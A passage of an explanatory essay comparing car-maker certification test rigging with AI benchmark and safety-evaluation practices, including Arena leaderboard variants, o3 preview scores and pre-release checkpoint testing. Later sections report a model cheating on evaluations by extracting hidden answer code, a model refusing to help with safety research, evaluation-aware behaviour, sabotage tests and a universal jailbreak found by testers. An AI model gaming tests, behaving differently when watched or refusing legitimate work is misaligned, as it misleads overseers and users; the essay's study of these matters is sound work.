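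Toyota explained that the altered software made the results look smoother and less variable. The Toyota Industries Special Investigation Committee's *調査報告書 (概要版)* (2024) gives a second reason. European rules allow the measured power to differ from the declared figure by up to 2%, but staff believed that Japanese rules allowed no such margin and that the measurement had to exceed the declared figure. Because engines vary slightly, the one tested might have fallen just short. Staff also worried that an uneven torque curve would prompt awkward questions at Toyota. They knew that changing the settings was improper, but did not think they were misrepresenting the engine, because it had been within the European margin during development.

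Toyota Industries said in its defence that engines sampled from production met its shipping standard. That standard allowed power to deviate by 5% from the declared figure, in line with international rules for production checks. An engine declared at 150 kilowatts could therefore leave the factory producing 142.5 kilowatts. The sampling shows that the declared figures were roughly right, but not that production engines would have passed the test as staff understood it.

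Customers' engines did not contain this software, so it was not a defeat device, and measuring an ordinary production engine would have avoided its effect. Production checks lose this advantage if the manufacturer also alters the sampled engines. The committee found that Toyota Industries had done this with some engines for forklifts and construction machinery. For one forklift engine, staff changed the exhaust-recirculation setting before the checks, which probably lowered the soot reading. Another engine produced less soot at lower speeds, and they ran it at about 2,200 revolutions per minute instead of its proper test speed of about 2,500. Both engines passed the production checks for years. When the company repeated the long-running durability test after the scandal broke, the soot exceeded the legal limit.

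### Revocations and a temporary halt

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, inspected Daihatsu between 21 December 2023 and 9 January 2024. On 26 January it revoked approval of the truck versions of the Gran Max, Town Ace and Bongo. It said Daihatsu had obtained the approvals by improper means, because the vehicles it tested had a different structure from those in the application. MLIT's main example was airbags fired by a timer. Toyota accepted that the airbag tests had not used mass-produced parts and that this broke the preconditions for certification. Daihatsu could no longer mass-produce the trucks for Japan, but those it had already built kept their approval.

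The Move and the Cast had also passed with timer-fired airbags, but Daihatsu had stopped making both models in June 2023. Revoking their approval would have had little practical effect, because revocation does not affect vehicles that have already been built.

Toyota Industries lost the approvals of two industrial engines in April 2023 and three more in March 2024. When MLIT announced the second round of revocations, it had found no misconduct that justified revoking approval of the three car engines, according to The Japan Times' *Toyota Industries punished for data rigging* (2024). Shipments of the car engines had stopped on 29 January, and MLIT allowed them to resume on 27 February after finding that the engines met the standards.

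| Product | Special sample | Later check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Max, Town Ace and Bongo trucks | Airbags fired by timer | Failed a fuel-leak standard | Approval revoked |
| Move, Cast and sister models | Airbags fired by timer | Met the standards | No revocation; production already over |
| Two forklift engines (4Y and 1FS) | Rewritten control software | Within emission limits, according to the company | Approval revoked |
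| Construction engine (1KD) | Rewritten control software | Exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit | Approval revoked |
| Three car diesel engines | Adjusted fuel injection | Met the standards | Shipments stopped for four weeks |

MLIT called the rewriting of the industrial engines' software "particularly malicious" and objected that the tested engines had a different control method from those in the application. The car engines also had altered settings, so this alone does not explain the difference in treatment. It probably mattered that the industrial tests concerned pollutants with legal limits, while the car tests concerned a declared power figure that was close to the truth. The committee also put the car engines in a separate category from misconduct aimed at obtaining approval. This seems a little generous, since staff had wanted to ensure that the measurement exceeded the declared figure.

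### Would the vehicles have passed anyway?

Daihatsu's staff often justified their actions by saying that the vehicles were safe, and later tests mostly support that claim. MLIT checked every model with a confirmed irregularity except one still in development. By June 2024 it had found that 42 of 45 models and all four engines met the standards (*ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について*, 2024). For current owners, these results are better evidence than the original tests because they concern the cars as sold.

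The three models that failed, the Gran Max, Town Ace and Bongo trucks, did not meet the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear collision, and MLIT told Daihatsu to recall them. In January Toyota had assured owners that Daihatsu had confirmed the trucks' safety and that they could go on using them "without any problem". Daihatsu had also consulted TÜV Rheinland Japan, a certification company, about whether its checks were valid. Since Daihatsu builds all three trucks, the three failures may come from a single fault. But they show that a manufacturer can wrongly believe its product would have passed, even after an internal investigation.

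Daihatsu's checks had also found that the doors of the Cast and its Toyota version, the Pixis Joy, might not unlock after a side collision. Neither model was among those MLIT finally failed, but Daihatsu discovered the problem only because the scandal had forced it to check these cars again.

Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) can revoke an approval obtained by improper means, even if the product meets the standard. Failing the standard is a separate ground for revocation. Parliament added the improper-means ground in 2017, after Mitsubishi Motors had manipulated fuel-economy tests, according to MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), an expert panel's report on preventing such misconduct.

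Toyota Industries repeated the durability tests on its 4Y and 1FS forklift engines and found the emissions within the legal limits, as it reported in *エンジン国内認証に関する調査結果について* (2024). MLIT revoked both approvals anyway because of how the company had obtained them.

One reason for this policy is that type approval replaces individual checks. In principle, the Japanese government checks every vehicle, but it exempts mass-produced ones because it has examined the design in advance and satisfied itself that the manufacturer will make them all alike. If the manufacturer submits a special sample, the government has not examined the design it is exempting. Even if the production cars do well in tests years later, customers will have been driving unexamined cars in the meantime.

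Excusing a special sample because a proper test was passed later would also give a manufacturer short of time a reason to submit one and run the proper test only if caught. Most special samples would then have no consequences for the manufacturer. The panel also warned that misconduct undermines trust between countries that recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 UN agreement.

The case against revocation is that it also hurts people who did nothing wrong. The panel noted that suppliers can suffer severe losses when production stops and that dealers face criticism from customers. This harm is hard to justify if the product is safe and the irregularity was trivial, as with the Copen's impact speed. MLIT seems to have accepted this argument, since it revoked approvals for only three of the 46 Daihatsu models involved and ordered the company to reform its procedures.

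### What company-commissioned investigations can establish

Both scandals came to light outside routine government checks. In late 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked Toyota Industries about old durability data, and the company discovered the problems while preparing its answer. Daihatsu said in April 2023 that someone had reported the door linings internally, but its committee later wrote that a report to an outside body had exposed the matter. The committee took this as a sign that employees did not trust the company to correct itself. Staff had used Daihatsu's internal hotline 1,968 times since 2011, apparently without anyone reporting the misconduct.

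The committees had good access once they started. Daihatsu's committee held 327 interviews with 147 people, searched the electronic data of 37 and received survey answers from 3,642 employees. An outside laboratory might have noticed a timer wired to an airbag, but it could not have learned that the control unit did not exist yet or how the testers justified the timer to themselves.

The committees are less reliable on how far up the responsibility went. Daihatsu's committee found almost no sign that anyone above group leader had ordered or tolerated the misconduct, though it blamed top management for the impossible schedules. But the absence of orders is weak evidence that senior managers didn't know. At Toyota Industries in 2013, a group manager emailed his superior asking what to do about an engine whose durability test had gone wrong shortly before production. The superior thought that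 meeting the deadline would require breaking the rules but did not want to say so in writing, so he did not reply. The group manager then calculated the result from estimated data.

Both committees' investigations were also limited. The Daihatsu committee looked for deliberate misconduct and left Daihatsu to judge whether the vehicles met the legal standards. The Toyota Industries committee did not examine whether the industrial engines met the emission limits, and it covered only Japanese approvals because foreign authorities were already involved. For one of the three car engines, it could not interview some of the people involved, so it never fully established why they had changed the software.

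A committee can also miss cases. MLIT confirmed the 142 irregularities that Daihatsu had reported for Japan and found 14 more, according to its *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024). Nine of the 14 were altered test vehicles, a much larger share than in the committee's count. Altered vehicles may be harder to find than false entries. An investigator can spot a changed number by comparing the submitted report with the laboratory's original, but a collision test destroys the car, and the paperwork will look consistent if nobody recorded the alteration.

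Companies may miss more misconduct when they investigate themselves without an outside committee. After the two scandals, MLIT told 85 manufacturers to check their own applications. Mazda reported rewriting engine-control software for power tests, and Toyota reported that it too had used timers to fire airbags in collision tests. Toyota's first report covered seven models, and on 5 July 2024 it told MLIT that it had found no further misconduct. MLIT's inspectors then found irregularities in seven more models, including side-collision tests with door parts that differed from those in production. In another case, staff had tested the wrong steering wheel and put a photograph of the right one in the report.

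## Benchmark scores earned by AI versions that were not released

AI developers can publish test scores without anyone's approval, but a high place on a well-known leaderboard helps them win customers. In April 2025, an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on Arena, a site first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena.

### How Arena turns blind votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle. It can't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Instead, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model a score such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On Arena's scale, the predicted chance that model A beats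 model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%.

The score measures how often visitors prefer a model's answers. Visitors notice tone and layout at once but may not check facts, so a developer can probably gain points by making a model chattier.

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site with a Berkeley laboratory, first published rules for the leaderboard in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). The rules limited the leaderboard to models that other people could use, either because the developer had published the weights or because it offered the model through a programming interface or a public service. Developers could also test unreleased models under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a model at any time. LMSYS did not ask them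 to show that the model they eventually released was the one they had tested.

### The Llama 4 entry

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and published its weights. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reported that "Llama 4 Maverick" ranked second on a leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction after realising that the model in second place was not the Maverick that Meta had released.

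Willison had missed a phrase in Meta's announcement. In a launch post that Willison also reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that Maverick offered an excellent ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score belonged to a different version from the one Meta released, and Al-Dahle did not explain how the two differed.

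On 8 April Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model customised to appeal to human voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

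Arena then added the downloadable version. By 11 April it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

### Disclosed tuning or concealment

Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions of its models and had optimised this one for chat. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly called its entry experimental. Meta put a warning in the name of the model it submitted, unlike the Daihatsu staff who cut the door linings. But the article also notes that Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

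A careful reader could have worked out from Meta's disclosure that the tested version differed from the released one, but Willison, who follows these releases closely, missed it at first. A customer who looked only at the ranking would have had little chance of noticing.

Arena shares the blame. Its published rules admitted only models that the public could use, and the experimental version does not seem to have qualified. In a statement quoted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Arena acknowledged that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release. Before putting the entry on the leaderboard, Arena could have asked whether it was the model about to be released.

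The evidence about intent is mixed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article about a later dispute, reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores by using an internal version. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", and added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, as reported in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was a senior insider, and his account suggests that the practice went beyond Arena. However, he was leaving to start a company and was criticising Meta more widely, and he did not say which model had produced which score. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry had access to Kingspan's internal emails, but no investigator has had access to Meta's.

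### Finding variants that developers tested in private

Three weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on Arena before the release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said Cohere's experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

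The researchers combined several datasets covering about two million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find private variants, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The records listed the models in each battle and their answers about their identity.

Meta's 27 variants were all active in March. The researchers also found ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. Some attributions may be wrong because a model can name the wrong developer, for instance if it was trained on another company's output. The researchers could also have missed variants that did not appear in their sample. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published list of factual objections to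 the study.

The evidence for earlier private testing is more circumstantial. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a different Google model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues thought Google was unlikely to have developed a new model in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once.

Arena could answer some of these questions from its own logs, which record how many variants each developer submitted, when it withdrew them and how they scored. Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of other developers' private variants, so they could not tell whether Meta's chosen version had outscored the other 26, or by how much.

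Even complete logs cannot establish that the same weights produced all the answers under one label when a model runs on its developer's servers, because Arena receives only the answers. Tests that try to identify a model from its answers can help, but they have problems of their own. Logs also do not record why a developer chose one variant over another. Readers of the 2,000 published battles could see that the experimental Maverick wrote in an unusual style, but the evidence that Meta had tuned it for conversation came from Meta.

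### How much a developer gains by picking the best of several scores

Testing many variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Suppose a developer submits $N$ such variants, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The best score will exceed the true score by the largest of the $N$ errors. The chance that every error is below $x$ is $\Phi(x/s)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean of this distribution is the expected inflation, which is about $1.5s$ for ten variants and $2.0s$ for 27.

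On Arena, the standard error of a model's score, $s$, depends on the number of votes. For two evenly matched models, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven points in score. After 1,000 votes, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so $s$ is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, $s$ is about 6 points. These rough figures ignore ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores.

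| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5s | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0s | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 | 14 |

Arena reached a similar result in its reply to the study, calculating that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would inflate the best score by about 11 points. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulations. One summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. These gains would require the scores to have a standard deviation of roughly 65 and 27 points respectively, far more than voting noise can produce after thousands of votes.

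In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the size of the simulated gain came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that the simulation mixed random error with real differences between variants. Arena is right about the random error, but developers don't usually submit identical variants.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to the live Arena site twice without telling Arena that the two were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the uncertainty intervals, each about 20 points either way, overlapped. The gap is about what chance would produce. But customers who read only the ranks would have seen two identical models several places apart, and the developer could have kept the better result.

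The researchers then submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Given the reported intervals, the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the difference is probably real, though one pair cannot show how much variants usually differ.

If variants really differ, noise accounts for only a small part of the gain from choosing the best. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 25 points and voting adds an error of 6 points. The winner's measured score will then be about 40 points above the average variant's true score, and only about two of those points will be luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument if the developer releases the winner, because customers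 then get most of those 40 points.

If the developer releases one of the others, customers on average get none of the 40 points. Collecting more votes only makes the unreleased version's score more precise. The release of a different version is the most plausible explanation for Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. Voting noise of 13 to 22 points might move a model by several places, but it seems unlikely to account for 30. The published battles also showed a clear difference in style.

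Even a real advantage on Arena may not carry over to other uses. Private testing gives a developer more of the prompts that visitors type, and Singh and colleagues found that running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. The result still suggests that a developer can tune a model to this kind of prompt without improving it in general.

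### Arena's rules after Llama 4

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena did neither, but said it would state explicitly that every developer could test several variants. It argued that large laboratories submit more models because they develop more, and pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

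According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has marked a model's score "preliminary" if the model was first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes reduce the inflation that comes from picking a lucky score. If a model had 3,000 votes before release and gets another 3,000 afterwards, combining them halves the inflation. But many people will see the score at launch, before the new votes arrive.

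The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, contains the rule most relevant to the Llama 4 case. A developer can have a model listed before its general release if it first offers the model openly on Arena. The developer must confirm in writing that this model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

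Under this rule, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick, withdraw it or make a false statement. However, Arena does not say how it would discover a difference, so the rule relies mainly on the developer's word. The rule also covers only this early-release route, so a developer that tests anonymously gives no such confirmation, though Arena replaces the preliminary score as votes on the released model come in.

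The tested configuration may also differ from the public one. Arena's April 2026 policy allowed developers to choose a system prompt for the test of a public model, and other users of the model might not have had that prompt. By October 2026, Arena had removed the sentence allowing this from its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, without saying whether developers could still choose a prompt.

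Arena has become more careful about names. Many entries now include a date or a reasoning level, which is a setting for how much computing a model uses before it answers. In September 2025 Arena gave separate entries to copies of the image generator Seedream 4 on different hosting services. In March 2026 it added the date to the name of an older version of an xAI image model, because the plain name now referred to a newer version. In July 2026, however, Arena restricted the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards to votes cast since 1 July, and its changelog gives no reason. This would make sense if the model or its settings had changed, but outsiders cannot tell whether they had.

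### The preview and release of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 also scored much higher before its release than afterwards, but the two tested versions differed in configuration as well as model. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it on the same kind of semi-private 100-puzzle set.

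| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Release, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Release, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

At its high reasoning setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first. At the medium setting, ARC Prize counted seven missing answers as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

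OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists four other differences. The released version could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released version directly on them.

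OpenAI made the changes together, so it isn't possible to say how much of the drop came from each. When the preview used 172 times as much computing power, its score rose by only 12 percentage points, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle instead of $26, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The gap between the cheaper preview result and the release at medium reasoning was about 23 points. Less computing power could explain a gap that size only if the cut was very large or if scores fall faster when computing power is already low. The differences in training probably mattered too, but ARC Prize never tested a preview without the puzzle training.

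FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of them "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had also published a lower figure as a lower bound. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI and Epoch AI may also have used different sets of problems.

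Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts), more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch AI used.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. A score above 25% on 180 problems means at least 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. If nearly all of the earlier problems were also in the later set, the released o3 must have failed on many that the preview had solved. Epoch AI's testers also limited how much text a model could produce on each problem. In November 2025 they raised that limit tenfold because newer models kept reaching it, so the computing budget can affect scores on this test.

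OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original FrontierMath problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access is a reason to give more weight to Epoch AI's own results, though it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

OpenAI was more open about o3 than Meta was about Maverick. It presented the model in December as a preview, mentioned that it used a lot of computing power, and confirmed when it released the product that the model had changed. ARC Prize put a notice at the top of its original article on the day of the release. Still, people who in April remembered o3 as the model that scored 88% had the wrong expectation of what they were buying.

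### Changing scores for GPT-6 Astra

A dispute in September 2026 concerned scores that depended on settings. OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it about two hours later with several different numbers. Forlini compared copies saved by an internet archive and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The reported score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a hard set of mathematics problems changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%.

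One of the changes resembles the o3 case. OpenAI raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and that it was considering changing the score back. The mistake made Astra's lead over the older model look smaller, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI was trying to make Astra look better.

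Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, show how much the software around a model can matter. ARC Prize measured 99.9% when Astra had a particularly powerful harness (scaffolding) and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI's announcement gave 99.99%. A customer without the stronger harness should expect something closer to the lower figure on similar tasks, even with the same model.

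OpenAI said that the changes were corrections and that scores normally vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, scaffolding and run. It also said in the announcement that each score was the maximum at any reasoning level. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are often still adjusting these settings just before a launch. Chen wanted companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score.

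Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, were more suspicious, saying that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. If a developer reports only the best run, the best-of-N calculation applies to repeated tests of one model just as it does to variants on Arena. Reuel and Hardy also noted that OpenAI's technical document for Astra did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance would produce.

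## AI checkpoints given to safety evaluators before release

Before releasing a new model, the large AI developers test whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and whether it deceives users or complies with harmful requests. They publish the results in a report, which most call a system card. Some also let outside evaluators test the model. Much of this testing happens while the developer is still adjusting the model, so the results often come from a checkpoint that customers never use.

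Readers can easily miss that test results came from an earlier checkpoint than the released model. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded from OpenAI's own benchmark results that o1 was worse in many ways than the earlier preview. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* reports the reply of an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who said that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the released version, which should be better than the tested checkpoint. OpenAI had disclosed that some results came from a near-final checkpoint. It described the later changes as small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that its earlier safety results still applied.

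### What each evaluator received

How closely the tested version matches the product varies. All the evaluations in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) used a near-final checkpoint, so the card contains no results for the released weights.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the snapshot worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, while another model played the users and made up the results of the snapshot's tool calls. The team found no sabotage, though the snapshot often refused to help with safety research. Availability problems led the team to use the released Opus 4.5 instead for one test of whether the model could recognise an evaluation. They thought this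 made little difference, since the two versions had given very similar results on related measures.

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, states that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a "representative launch checkpoint" and another with reduced refusals for its biology tests.

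UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its outside testers confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test that configuration itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

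METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, came closest to testing the product. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. OpenAI also let METR see the model's raw reasoning.

| Model | Tester | Version tested | Tests of the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | Near-final checkpoint | None in the model card |
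| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot | Some, on recognising evaluations |
| GPT-5.5 (biology) | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, filters off | Planned |
| GPT-5.5 (biology) | CAISI | "Representative" checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 (cyber safeguards) | UK AISI | Safeguards before OpenAI's fix | Could not verify the final configuration |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Yes |

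Even with the final checkpoint, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The choice of how to count cheating probably affected the estimate far more than any late adjustment to the weights would have. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

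### Reasons for testing a different version

UK AISI's jailbreak shows the value of early testing, because OpenAI learned of the weakness in time to fix it before launch. But once OpenAI had changed the safeguards, the test result no longer applied to the product, and only a second test could have shown whether the fix worked.

Early access also helps evaluators prepare. Souly and colleagues designed some of their sabotage scenarios after seeing how an earlier checkpoint of Opus 4.5 behaved, then ran them on the later snapshot. If they had only had access to the final model, they would have had to do both in the time left before release.

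Evaluators also ask for models without safeguards, because safeguards offer little protection if an attacker finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. Testing without them gives an upper estimate of the harm the model could do. Nobody sells this version, but it makes the product look more dangerous, whereas Daihatsu's cut door linings could only make its cars look safer. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons, though it did not think the model had reached its threshold for helping to create novel ones.

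Even with a model's filters switched off, evaluators can underestimate its abilities. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 checkpoints without filters, but the checkpoints had also learned in training to refuse dangerous requests. They refused so often on one set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about their ability. A "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, avoids this problem, but the extra training used to make one can damage its abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) notes that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and recommends testing both versions.

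### Which results carry over to the released model

If a checkpoint can do something, the released model usually can too. In its own report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio says the later checkpoint scored 52.0% on practical virology questions, higher than every human expert who took the test. Slight changes in the final two weeks are unlikely to have removed that knowledge. Even if the released model refuses to answer such questions, a jailbreak might get it to answer.

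A finding that a checkpoint lacks an ability is less reliable, because later training may add it. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots are often less capable than the deployed model. More computing power at the time of use can have the same effect. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but works on an answer along several lines in parallel, and OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for it. On a test of the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' score of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI found this difference because it tested Pro separately where it thought the parallel setting might matter. The difference did not change the safeguards OpenAI required, because it already treated the model as highly capable in biology.

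OpenAI seems to have published less about the previous Pro model. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports finding no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro and says the system card for GPT-5.4 covered only the Thinking version. OpenAI may have tested the Pro version privately. GPT-5.5 Pro's results suggest that a more powerful setting may exceed a limit even when the ordinary setting stays below it.

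Claims about behaviour depend more on the exact version and configuration than claims about capability do. SecureBio found that the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. However, it had tested GPT-5.4 with the safety classifiers on and the checkpoint with them off, so it said it could draw no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests in deployment. Testing without the classifiers made SecureBio's capability results more informative, but it made the refusal results almost useless for predicting what customers would see.

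Test results also depend on the model's settings. In UK AISI's tests, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. It also refused slightly less often with reasoning. Even if the tested and released versions had identical weights, a model that recognised the test might behave differently in use, as a car with a defeat device does. The team found that the snapshot and the released Opus 4.5 were closely matched in their ability to recognise evaluations, but this is not direct evidence that they would sabotage research at the same rate.

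Because Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model weights, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would behave about as well as Mythos 5. This is a good argument about tendencies that come from training, such as deceiving users, but it cannot replace testing each product's safeguards, which are outside the shared model.

Developers often leave those safeguards out of routine behaviour tests too. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests on the models without system-level safeguards, to make sure the models themselves met its standard. If the safeguards work, customers should see fewer harmful answers than these tests suggest.

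OpenAI has tried to measure how well such results predict behaviour after release. It took old ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and used an automatic grader to count violations. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real answers. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.2, which is good for such rare events. However, the simulated and real models were the same, so the check did not test the effect of changes made between a test and a release. OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed the method too much.

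Evaluators checking claims about safeguards need the configuration that customers will use. A small change to a classifier could fix the vulnerability that UK AISI found, or introduce another. UK AISI's result neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's assurance about its fix, which may well be right.

### Longer access or the final version

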